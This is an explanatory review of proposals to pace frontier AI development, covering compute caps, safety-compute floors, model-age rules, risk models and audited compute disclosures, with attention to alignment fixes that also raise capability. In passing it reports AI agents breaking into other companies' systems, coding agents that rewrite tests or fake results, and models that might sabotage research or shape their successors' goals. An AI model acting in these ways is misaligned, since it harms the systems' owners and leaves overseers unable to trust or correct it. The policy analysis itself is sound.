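Carlsmith is more hopeful that rivals might hold back than Anthropic is in its policy. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other does, but only 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if you expect the other country to, but if you expect it to wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so waiting can be better even for a country that cares only about itself. A halt could therefore hold if each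 side trusted the other to keep to it, which is why so much of the proposed treaties is about inspection.

### Plan S

The most restrictive of these proposals is Plan S, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades.

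The plan limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

- The coalition bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that.
- Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.

The coalition would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility.

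These limits would weaken if algorithms kept improving. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, a training run at the upper limit five years from now would be as capable as one 243 times larger today. They therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. On this reasoning, an alignment fix that also makes training more efficient threatens the whole agreement, however much it improves alignment.

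The plan would let people keep using existing AI, and it allows safe AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. It also permits training between the two limits, but only with approved methods. Inspectors would treat a new method as evidence of banned research. The main text contains no general exemption for alignment research and no rule for an alignment fix that raises capability.

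The earlier case of InstructGPT shows how tight these rules could be. In 2022, the RLHF training of its largest version took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the lower limit. But the plan counts total training, and the underlying GPT-3 model had taken about 3 × 10²³, so OpenAI would have needed approval. Inspectors working from a list of established methods would then have had to decide how to treat RLHF, which was fairly new for language models.

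Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. These runs would need approval too, even though the fix slightly *lowered* capability. The half-hour experiments run by Chen and colleagues' agents would fall far below the lower limit. Only the ban on research could apply to them, and officials would struggle to detect work that needs a single chip.

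An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The main text doesn't specify who would classify a disputed alignment project. Neither government would easily leave that decision to the other, since each could see the other's alignment fix as cheating if it also raised capability.

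Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse. Researchers would have to build this record without training larger models, and perhaps without using new methods on medium-sized ones.

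A shorter pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research, as Carlsmith hopes. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and may not be aligned well enough for people to trust their work. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them is the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.

Much therefore depends on how long a halt would last. If it held for decades, researchers might make up for having to forgo alignment fixes that also raise capability. Scher and colleagues accept that it could fail sooner, for instance if a government secretly cheats. Countries might then resume the race with only the alignment methods the treaty had let researchers develop.

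## July and August 2026: funding safety research that must be published

Under Plan S, alignment researchers might wait decades for permission to train larger models. By contrast, the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that companies could keep developing AI but would have to set aside part of their computing power for safety research and publish the findings. The group wrote its proposals in about a week, in response to an open letter from AI company employees.

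### A letter that left the method open

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, warns that automated AI research could push capability beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the letter asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

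The letter eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff these companies had on LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

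The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate", as thezvi quotes him. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. The letter's wording covers both, and the Institute for Progress complained that "pacing" was vague enough to describe many different policies. The letter also doesn't indicate how to treat alignment research that raises capability.

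### A floor for serving customers

In July, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its pacing plan starts with an international agreement, whereas the US government could carry out the August proposals alone.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers as examples.

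Serving customers means running finished models to answer their requests, so the company keeps earning money while it does less research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research, including training. If capability work used nearly all of the research half, the two floors would cut capability work's share about tenfold.

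A floor on shares doesn't limit total computing power, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, after about 20 months, 5% of the total would be as much computing power as 50% was at the start. The AI Futures Project would therefore have the government measure the capability of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors accordingly.

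A company might also do research through its customers, by selling access to a firm that uses the model to produce training data and then buying the data. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data. The second promise would also block some alignment work, such as correcting a model using conversations in which it misled a customer.

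### Why the safety research must be public

The other floor is for transparent safety compute, computing power reserved for safety research whose results and code the company must publish. A company could also donate this compute to outside safety nonprofits. The AI Futures Project credits Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, with inspiring the idea.

With an ordinary quota for safety research, an inspector would have to decide which projects count. The AI Futures Project doubts that inspectors could do this for mixed projects that the company understands far better than they do. For example, if a company trains a model to stop rewriting its tests, it can truthfully call the project honesty training, and an inspector can't easily find out whether the company chose it to get a better coding model. If the rule requires publication, the inspector only has to check that the company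 published the work.

Publication is also supposed to remove the motive for cheating:

1. A company uses some of its transparent safety compute to look for a better training method.
2. It pays the whole cost of the computing.
3. It has to publish the method and the code.
4. Its rivals adopt the method without having paid for it, so the company gains no lead over them.

Suppose the project uses $100 million of computing. If the company could keep the result secret, it would earn an extra $300 million, with $240 million coming from business won from rivals and $60 million from existing customers who buy more because the product has improved. If the company publishes the method and every rival copies it, the $240 million disappears, and the company has spent $100 million to earn $60 million.

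The table compares this with three cases in which publication is a weaker deterrent. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Business won from rivals | Extra sales to existing customers | Profit after computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 240 | 60 | 200 |
| Published, and all rivals copy it | 0 | 60 | −40 |
| Published, but some rivals can't use it | 120 | 60 | 80 |
| Published, but rivals get only two-thirds of the benefit | 80 | 60 | 40 |
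| Published and copied, but customers everywhere buy more | 0 | 150 | 50 |

Some rivals may be unable to use a method because it works only on very large clusters of chips. If half of the $240 million would come from rivals without such clusters, the company still wins that half.

Rivals that have enough chips may lack the know-how. A paper and its code leave out much of what the staff learned by trial and error, and the company may have private data that makes the method work better. In the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the same group considers a much more open system in which companies publish nearly all their research. It guesses that even then only about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak, because some of it consists of large datasets. In the example, the project is profitable if the company keeps more than a sixth of its lead after publication.

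The last case is the most relevant to coupled fixes. Businesses may hesitate to buy coding agents that fake their test results. If one company publishes a fix and every company's agents become more reliable, the whole market grows, and the first company may recover its costs without gaining a lead. Requiring publication therefore does little to discourage the kind of capability work that alignment fixes are most likely to involve.

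The table also treats the $100 million as a cost the company could avoid, but the floor requires the company to spend it on published research of some kind, so the choice is between a published capability project and a published safety project. If the safety project would bring in only $20 million, by preventing some embarrassing failures, the company would prefer the capability project, which would bring in $60 million even if every rival copied the result.

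So the rule would remove the $240 million, which is most of the advantage that capability projects have over safety projects, but some motive for capability work would remain. Publication would also make blatant cheating easy to spot, because anyone could read what the company had done. Donating the computing power to nonprofits would avoid more of the problem, since they have no AI products to sell.

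None of this discourages honest alignment research that happens to raise capability, and publication multiplies its effect on capability. Suppose four companies each discover a fix that adds two points to any model's capability score, and that the gains add up. Each company gains two points if they all keep their fixes secret and eight if they all publish them. Publishing also makes all four companies' models better behaved, which is a large benefit, but a regulator who wanted slower progress would have to offset the extra six points elsewhere, perhaps by raising the customer floor.

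### Starting at 5%

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5% rather than 25%, low enough that little would go wrong even if companies in effect used all of it for capability. Companies would publish the results of everything they ran on this computing power, and all the code apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to hold back more. The auditors would see the complete records and would be instructed to make sure any capability progress was published. The government would adjust these arrangements until they produced safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the floor.

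Someone still has to tell safety work from capability work under this procedure. An auditor must recognise capability progress to decide whether a redaction hides it, and so must the official who decides whether to raise the floor. thezvi likes the idea of a minimum for safety work but sees "obvious problems pinning down what that means". But the task is easier than running an ordinary quota, because the official judges a whole programme of finished work instead of approving each project in advance, and outside researchers can read most of it and object.

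Auditors also need access that a company can't withdraw when their findings become inconvenient. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluation organisation METR, the only working example of employee-level access, is voluntary. Another replied that bank examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced.

It is unclear whether the US government could create such a right quickly. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose pacing "with essentially no further preparation". One reader answered that no existing statute mentions how companies allocate computing power, and that a new law and the rules to implement it would take four to six years. Another objected that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A long delay would matter because the AI Futures Project's members give median dates between 2027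 and 2030 for the full automation of software engineering, and they want strict pacing to begin by then. They recommend testing a safety floor of 5% to 20% right away.

### Letting auditors estimate the spillover

The AI Futures Project considers another version of the safety floor about as promising, in which companies would keep their safety research private. Auditors would check that the research was about safety and estimate how much each company would gain by using any capability insights from it in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor to account for these spillovers.

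Auditing deals with coupled fixes more directly than publication does. If auditors found that a fix for reward hacking would make the company's next model much better at coding, the government would know that this part of the safety budget was also paying for capability. Rivals wouldn't get the gain, and the research could use the company's real models and code.

But the auditors would have to predict how a method will perform in models that don't exist yet. Researchers have rarely measured this, even for small models. The company would know more than the auditors about its plans for its next model, and it would have a reason to play down the value of its discoveries if a large spillover led to tighter limits.

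It is also unclear how the government should use the estimate. If it lowers the safety floor whenever spillovers are large, it cuts funding for alignment research that works. If the freed computing power then goes to capability research, progress speeds up further. A lower safety floor would slow progress only if the customer floor rose to match.

### What publication costs

A company that has to publish its experiments will hesitate to run them on its most valuable systems. Under a strict publication rule, Anthropic might have avoided revealing its production code by using a simpler substitute for its training methods in its study of how reward hacking spreads into other misbehaviour. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback and hopes redactions will reduce it, but every redaction also makes it easier to hide capability work.

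A publication requirement could also distort the choice of research topics. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns of "safety theater", in which companies avoid research that might make them look bad. A company that must publish every test of its model's misbehaviour may run fewer tests, or choose tests the model will pass.

Publication also helps foreign competitors, who can read American research without being subject to American limits. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies lead their Chinese rivals by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and using American algorithms. One argument for pacing in the United States alone is that Chinese companies would then have less to copy. American companies would lose some of that advantage if they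 published a series of coupled fixes.

How much they would give away depends on security. If Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway, publishing them gives away little. A published fix would also make Chinese models better behaved, which benefits everyone if the main danger is an AI system that nobody controls. The AI Futures Project still limits its domestic proposal to safety research and reserves full openness for an international agreement. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that under full openness, everyone can see almost anything that one AI researcher can see, and anyone can run the same experiments.

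Full openness would also create a stronger incentive than the 25% floor. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers think it would be a shame to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a motive to explore the alternative before its rivals do. Exploring it would bring no advantage if companies had to share all their research, but if only safety research is public, a company can still explore it with its private 5%.

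### Allowing only older models to do AI research

Another of the AI Futures Project's options would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This is much stricter than Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days. The group suggests choosing either this rule or the customer floor, though a company could also have to meet a safety floor.

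The purpose is partly to delay when AI systems become able to sabotage research or pass their own goals to the next model. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a model used inside a company to automate AI research can shape the goals of its successors. By the time a successor capable of seizing power is ready for public release, it may be too late to intervene. Under the nine-month rule, the public could use a model for months before the model worked on its successor.

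Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and hadn't released the model to the public four months later. The rule would have let Anthropic release it immediately, but would have kept it out of AI research until about late November.

The rule has more effect when progress is fast. A nine-month-old model is nine points behind the newest if models gain one point a month on a capability index, and 90 points behind if they gain ten. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

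A rule without exemptions would slow alignment research along with other AI research. Chen and colleagues' agents, which found fixes for ten alignment failures, would have had to run on an older model. Companies might also have to use old models to monitor experiments with much more capable new ones. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

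Xiaomi's "hack agent", which searched training environments for weaknesses, shows why exemptions would be hard to write. Its searches were aimed at reducing reward hacking but also led to better environments for training coding models. If an exemption covered such work, a company could use its newest model for a central part of capability research. If it didn't, the company would have to use an older model, which would probably miss more weaknesses.

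The AI Futures Project suggests requiring a company to have some transparent safety compute and banning AI safety research on the rest of its computing power. A regulator could then identify exempt work by the machines it ran on, without judging its content. The company would have to publish what its newest models discovered on the transparent compute. But it could still profit from coupled fixes that are worth having even when rivals have them too, and a very capable model might find many.

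A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised two more problems with the rule. Capability could build up while companies got too little real-world feedback on alignment, though public use of the new models would supply some. It is also hard to say when training ends, since developers can keep changing a model after its release.

This second problem is serious for alignment fixes. Suppose a company has used a ten-month-old model for research since last month and discovers that the model fakes some of its results. If retraining the model to stop this restarts the nine-month wait, the company has a reason to keep using the model without fixing it. If retraining doesn't restart the wait, the company can keep making an old model more capable and call each change a fix. A regulator could allow small repairs, but would then need to limit how much capability a repair may add.

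Under the two floors, a developer could immediately apply the fix that raises its model's score from 98 to 102, but would have to share the fix with its rivals if it had used transparent safety compute to develop it. Under the model-age rule, the developer could also apply the fix and sell the repaired model at once, but might have to wait nine months before using it for AI research.

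## August to November 2026: modelling safety compute that also advances capability

Suppose a company meets the AI Futures Project's suggested floors and puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety research. If a unit of safety compute advances capability one fifth as much as a unit of capability compute, the company's effective capability share is

5% + 0.2 × 25% = 10%.

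The safety research has doubled the effective share, which would be 5% with no spillover. The share would be 17.5% at a spillover rate of 0.5 and 30% at a rate of 1, the same as if the company had no safety floor.

Doubling the effective share doesn't double the speed of progress, because research speeds up less than proportionally as compute grows. Working out how long a floor delays AI progress therefore requires a model of that progress.

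### The AI Futures Project's simulation

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added these floors to its forecasting model and assumed that spillover would give capability the equivalent of an extra 5% of compute, which matches the 0.2 rate above. The effect on capability is the same as requiring companies to use 90% of their compute for customers and letting them spend the rest on capability research.

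The simulated floors start at "Automated Coder", the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. The group ran the model with the median parameters of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It concluded that fixed shares add most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have the time later, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AI systems could help with alignment. Its rule allowing only older models to do AI research caused less delay early and more late.

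The length of the delay depends on the design as well as the spillover. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 would cause a delay of about a year.

### A model that includes customers

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a company should take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Gan's model also starts at Automated Coder. At "full speed", the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. After 18 months it reaches an endpoint, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

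Capability *F* runs from 0 to 1 over this period and grows at the rate

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

where *x* is the share of compute in capability research and *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The factor φ rises tenfold by the endpoint, because better models do research faster. Halving *x* slows research by 29% at any given level of capability and compute. It delays the endpoint by only 4.1 months, since the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

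Safety research builds up knowledge *S*, which reduces danger from then on. With a safety share *s*, each month adds

σ × [½ + ½√(*s*/5%)]

where σ is the amount that a month adds at full speed. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has released. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

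The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. The monthly hazard is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the hazard from running a model of capability *F* for a month, and *k* is the hazard from each further gain in capability, however quickly it comes. *H* is the total hazard over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

The regulator chooses the three shares to make *H* as small as possible, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received before the endpoint at full speed, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. Customers lose services when they get less compute or when better models reach them later.

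### Customers or capability research

Moving a unit of compute to safety directly adds the same safety knowledge whether it comes from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability but leaves people exposed for longer at each level. Under Gan's Proposition 1, taking compute from research reduces hazard more than taking it from customers exactly when the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure.

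At Gan's baseline allocation, the knowledge effect is 1.00 and the exposure effect is 0.18, so a unit of safety compute taken from research cuts 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the effects would be 0.56 and 0.90, and taking the compute from customers would cut hazard more.

Slowing capability research can also be worse for customers than taking safety compute from their share. At the endpoint, the company no longer needs compute for capability research. If customers can use that compute at once, slowing research makes them wait longer for it, and Gan finds that they lose less when safety compute comes from their share. If they can't use it, they lose less when safety compute comes from capability research. The result switches when customers' share of compute after the endpoint is 63.5%.

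The table gives the main results for the 11.5% limit.

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75.0% |
| 14.8% safety throughout, with the increase taken from customers | 57.7% |
| 25.8% safety at first, then 5%, with the increase taken from customers | 52.1% |
| Safety share changes in up to twelve steps, with the increase taken from customers | 51.0% |
| Twelve steps, and the rule may also cut capability research | 50.1% |

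The last row assumes that customers can't use the freed compute. If they can, cutting research gains almost nothing. Timing matters much more at this budget. The best twelve-step rule that takes compute only from customers starts with over a third of compute in safety and lowers that share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and customers lose less early on because the company has fewer chips and weaker models. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

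Cutting research becomes more useful if the regulator allows customers to lose more, or if the company starts with more of its compute in research. Above a research share of about 64%, capability research is the better place to take compute from, however much customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, so Anthropic's research share could still be below 64%.

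### What spillover changes

All these results assume no spillover from safety research to capability. Gan adds it in a separate exercise in which the regulator must commit to fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. In some of the 13 possibilities it covers, safety research is less productive or its findings apply less well to stronger models, and in three it also advances capability, at a rate of 0.2. Gan looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best feasible rule for a regulator who knew which possibility was true.

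If customers can use the freed compute, the chosen rule gives 50% of compute to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. Its regret is zero in all ten cases without spillover, and 0.2, 5.4 and 5.9 percentage points in the three cases with it. The 0.2-point figure comes from a case in which safety research is so weak that catastrophe is almost certain under any rule. In twelve variants with other parameters, the largest regret is 1.1 points without spillover and between 7.2 and 10.7 points with it.

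Gan replaces the capability share *x* with *x* + 0.2*s*, measured against the same sum at full speed. Under the chosen rule, this speeds up research by about 2%, and the endpoint arrives roughly six days early. The probability of catastrophe rises only from 58.1% to 58.7%, so the regret isn't mainly due to extra danger.

But customers also get better models sooner, so they lose less under the rule than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who knew about the spillover would have used the remaining budget for more safety research, reducing the probability to 53.2%. By Gan's equations, the budget would then allow a safety share of roughly 19%, with the increase still coming from customers.

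Gan tests only a spillover rate of 0.2. The same equations suggest that at a rate of 0.1 the budget would allow a safety share of about 17%, and that not knowing this would mean a loss of two to three points. So even a rate of 0.1 would matter more than any other uncertainty at this budget.

A regulator who wants to slow AI down would count the early arrival that saves customers money in Gan's model as a loss of time. Gan doesn't model the AI Futures Project's floors, but the equations can use their shares of 5% for capability research, 25% for safety research and 70% for customers, starting at Automated Coder. The table gives the results with Gan's other baseline numbers.

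| Spillover rate | Effective capability share | Delay to the endpoint | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15 months | 12% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10 months | 19% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 7 months | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 4 months | 35% |

A spillover rate of 0.2 shortens the delay by a third and raises the probability of catastrophe by about seven percentage points, compared with less than one point under Gan's own rule. Spillover matters more here because the floors leave so little ordinary capability research. An extra 5% of compute would double capability research that gets 5% of compute, but would add only a tenth to research that gets 50%.

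The floors still do far better than full speed, even at a rate of 1. This is partly because Gan assumes that 25% of compute produces the same safety knowledge however much capability it also produces. The result would be worse if a company filled its safety floor with capability projects that taught it little about safety. The floors would also exceed Gan's limit on lost services many times over, since customers would wait much longer for the best models. Without spillover, the floors would exceed the 12-month limit on delay too.

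Gan's equations also help explain why the AI Futures Project found that fixed shares slow the wrong part of the process. With no spillover, research under the floors starts at 32% of full speed. By the endpoint, it reaches 76% of the full-speed pace for that level of capability, because the company has had longer to add chips.

Spillover's effect on Gan's headline result, the fall from 75% to 51%, is less clear, because the rule behind that result changes the safety share over time and the spillover exercise covers only fixed shares. The rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety, so a spillover rate of 0.2 would make early research at least 5% faster. That would benefit customers somewhat but leave less time to learn before each later danger.

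### Assumed and measured numbers

Neither set of results is a forecast from data. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example in the AI Futures Project's August proposals, and the group stressed how uncertain the example was. The two models share several judgements, so agreement between them would be weak evidence.

Gan also uses the example's guess that regulation could cut the risk to 40%. The guess was about safety cases, but Gan treats it as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and chooses σ, the productivity of safety research, to match. The best customer-funded rule then leaves a 51% probability of catastrophe. That probability would be 58% if the pause only cut the risk to 50%, and 43% if the pause cut it to 30%.

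Other important numbers are assumptions, including the diminishing returns to safety compute and the division of hazard between running models and improving them. Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the endpoint. If it continues at full strength, the fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%. The comparison between customers and capability research changes much less under different assumptions about hazard, so it is more reliable than the probabilities.

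The spillover rate is also an assumption in both models, and the experiments on alignment fixes described earlier didn't measure it. Measuring it would require comparing how much a fix improves the capability of later AI models with how much the same compute would have improved it if spent on capability research. If a safety programme's findings added two points to a successor's score and capability research would have added ten, the rate would be 0.2.

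Spillover rates also vary widely between projects, which a single rate doesn't show. Suppose a company puts three-quarters of its safety compute into projects with no spillover, such as training on documents about well-behaved AI, and a quarter into projects with a rate of 0.8, such as preventing reward hacking in coding. The average rate is then 0.2. If the company moved all its safety compute to the second kind, its effective capability share under the floors would rise from 10% to 25%. A company that may devote only 5% to capability research has a strong reason to do this, but both models hold the rate constant.

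Even the amount of safety compute is uncertain. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. A label also doesn't show how much a project will help later models. Westover and Sheffield (2026) say in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify work by whether it will improve capability.

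An auditor might still be able to roughly estimate the rate for a whole programme. But if the estimate were only as narrow as 0.1 to 0.5, the effective capability share under the floors could be anywhere from 7.5% to 17.5%, and the delay, by Gan's equations, from about 12 months down to about 7.

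## November 2026: counting mixed research as capability research

A rule that depends on how much a safety programme will help later models is hard to apply if nobody can estimate that within a factor of five. Two proposals of 17 November 2026 avoid the need for such an estimate. Westover and Sheffield proposed a definition of capabilities activities, the uses of compute that a pacing rule counts as advancing capability. Larsen and Dean proposed that companies report how much compute they use for these activities, and then reduce it. When a project improves both safety and capability, Larsen and Dean count all of its compute as capability compute.

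### What the definition has to achieve

Westover and Sheffield want a definition that would work in legislation or in a voluntary commitment. They set three requirements:

- A large cut in the compute spent on capabilities activities must greatly slow AI progress.
- The cut must still have that effect if companies adjust or re-describe their work to escape the label.
- Reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

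The requirement about experts is easier to meet than it may sound. Two experts might disagree about whether a project will improve next year's model by 1% or 10%, but both can see that it filters training data.

A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety. They also want outsiders to have access to models, because access spreads power and shows people what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these exclusions prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both, which would make the work count as capability.

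They accept that the definition will misclassify some projects, and would much rather count a harmless project than exempt one that speeds up AI. Suppose a company reports that 15% of its compute goes to capability. If three of those 15 percentage points are pure safety work, the true figure is 12%. If three points of capability work are missing from the total, the true figure is 18%. In Gan's model, where the pace of research varies with the square root of its compute, research would run about 11% slower than the regulator intended in the first case and about 10% faster in the second. The errors are similar in size, but only undercounting undermines the slowdown. Overcounting hurts safety researchers, who must compete with capability teams for a limited budget.

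Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes the rule easier to enforce, but many alignment fixes take little compute to discover, including inoculation prompting and the ones Chen and colleagues' agents found. Discovering such a fix could improve later models while using almost none of the budget. The large training run that applied the fix would count, but that run would have counted without it too.

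### Which alignment work counts

Under Larsen and Dean's rule, compute counts if it has any positive effect on capability. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. On a plain reading, the rule would treat some common kinds of alignment work as follows:

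| Work | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running monitors that check for misuse | No | Larsen and Dean give these monitors their own category |
| Testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities | Probably not | The tests don't improve the model, unless the company uses the results to do so |
| Interpretability research to detect lying | Probably not | It would count if the company used the findings to train better models |
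| Reducing reward hacking in coding | Yes | The model solves more problems honestly, and the repaired tasks can train later models |
| Adding documents about well-behaved AI to base training | The run counts, with or without the documents | The documents slightly lowered test scores, but the run produces a more capable model |

Interpretability is the hardest case because a company may have to classify a project's compute before it knows what the project will lead to. For instance, nobody could have known in advance that interpretability research would inspire a way for models to handle longer texts.

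Larsen and Dean also use a looser definition in some places, where uncounted research may have "minimal" effects on capability rather than no positive effect at all. A fix that adds a tenth of a point to a coding score would count as capability research under the strict wording but might not under the loose one. They argue that the exact line isn't very important as long as a company can't use its uncounted internal compute in ways that greatly help capability. That is reasonable if the only aim is to slow progress, but a small difference in wording can change which fix a company chooses to fund.

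The rule's big advantage is that companies gain nothing by calling a project alignment research. If honesty training also makes a model better at coding, it counts as capability research, and the auditor doesn't need to dispute the label. Xiaomi's "hack agent", which was hard to place under a rule with exemptions for safety research, counts for the same reason.

### From computer logs to a published figure

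A week before these proposals, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that audited reports on compute should come before almost any other pacing measure. A company can evade nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research, including a limit on using its newest models, by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. A compute allocation disclosure is an audited report of how a company divides its computing power among uses. Larsen and Dean would produce one in four steps:

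1. **Log.** The company records every job on its chips and how many chip-hours the job used. For research jobs, it also records who was responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
2. **Classify.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability and other work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
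3. **Publish.** The company releases the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did *not* count as capability, chosen so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear.
4. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks the report.

The links between jobs help reviewers classify mixed research. If an agent working on a safety project launches a large training run, a reviewer can trace the run to that project in the log and classify the run separately.

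The random sample would expose large projects fairly quickly. If a company has mislabelled a project that uses 5% of its uncounted research compute, the project has a 79% chance of appearing in a given report with 30 independent draws. A project that uses 1% has only a 26% chance, but if it runs for a year it will almost certainly appear in at least one of 26 reports. Someone must then recognise it as capability work from its description. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

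Larsen and Dean worry about executives who lie, staff who deceive their own leaders, and misreporting without explicit deception, as people learn to describe their work in whatever way the measure rewards. For example, a team that needs more compute might write at length about how its method prevents cheating and say little about what it does for coding. Larsen and Dean propose that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, then move them somewhere with real liability, such as financial disclosures, which would give chief executives a good reason to check that the figures are true.

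They consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong incentives to get around it. They think additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. How reassuring this is depends on what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% for capability might use 21%, which would speed up research by about 18% in Gan's model. If it is a share of the reported figure, the company could use at most 15.9%, and the effect would be small.

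Disclosure lets a company prove to competitors and the public that it is holding back, but it doesn't slow AI development by itself. Larsen and Dean argue that a pacing rule can slow development only by reducing its inputs or by requiring safeguards that make those inputs less productive, such as a ban on reasoning that people can't read. A coupled fix makes the inputs more productive, so a regulator who required companies to adopt such fixes and did nothing else could speed up AI development.

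### What a cap would do

Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with an invented company. The figures for the paced company are one possible setting, which regulators could tighten or relax.

| Use of compute | Before pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic used for training | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
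| Research not counted as capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work therefore falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Customer traffic counts as capability work if the company trains on it or on a paraphrase of it, which removes one way of doing capability research through customers. Uncounted research nearly triples, so a team whose alignment work has no effect on capability would have much more compute.

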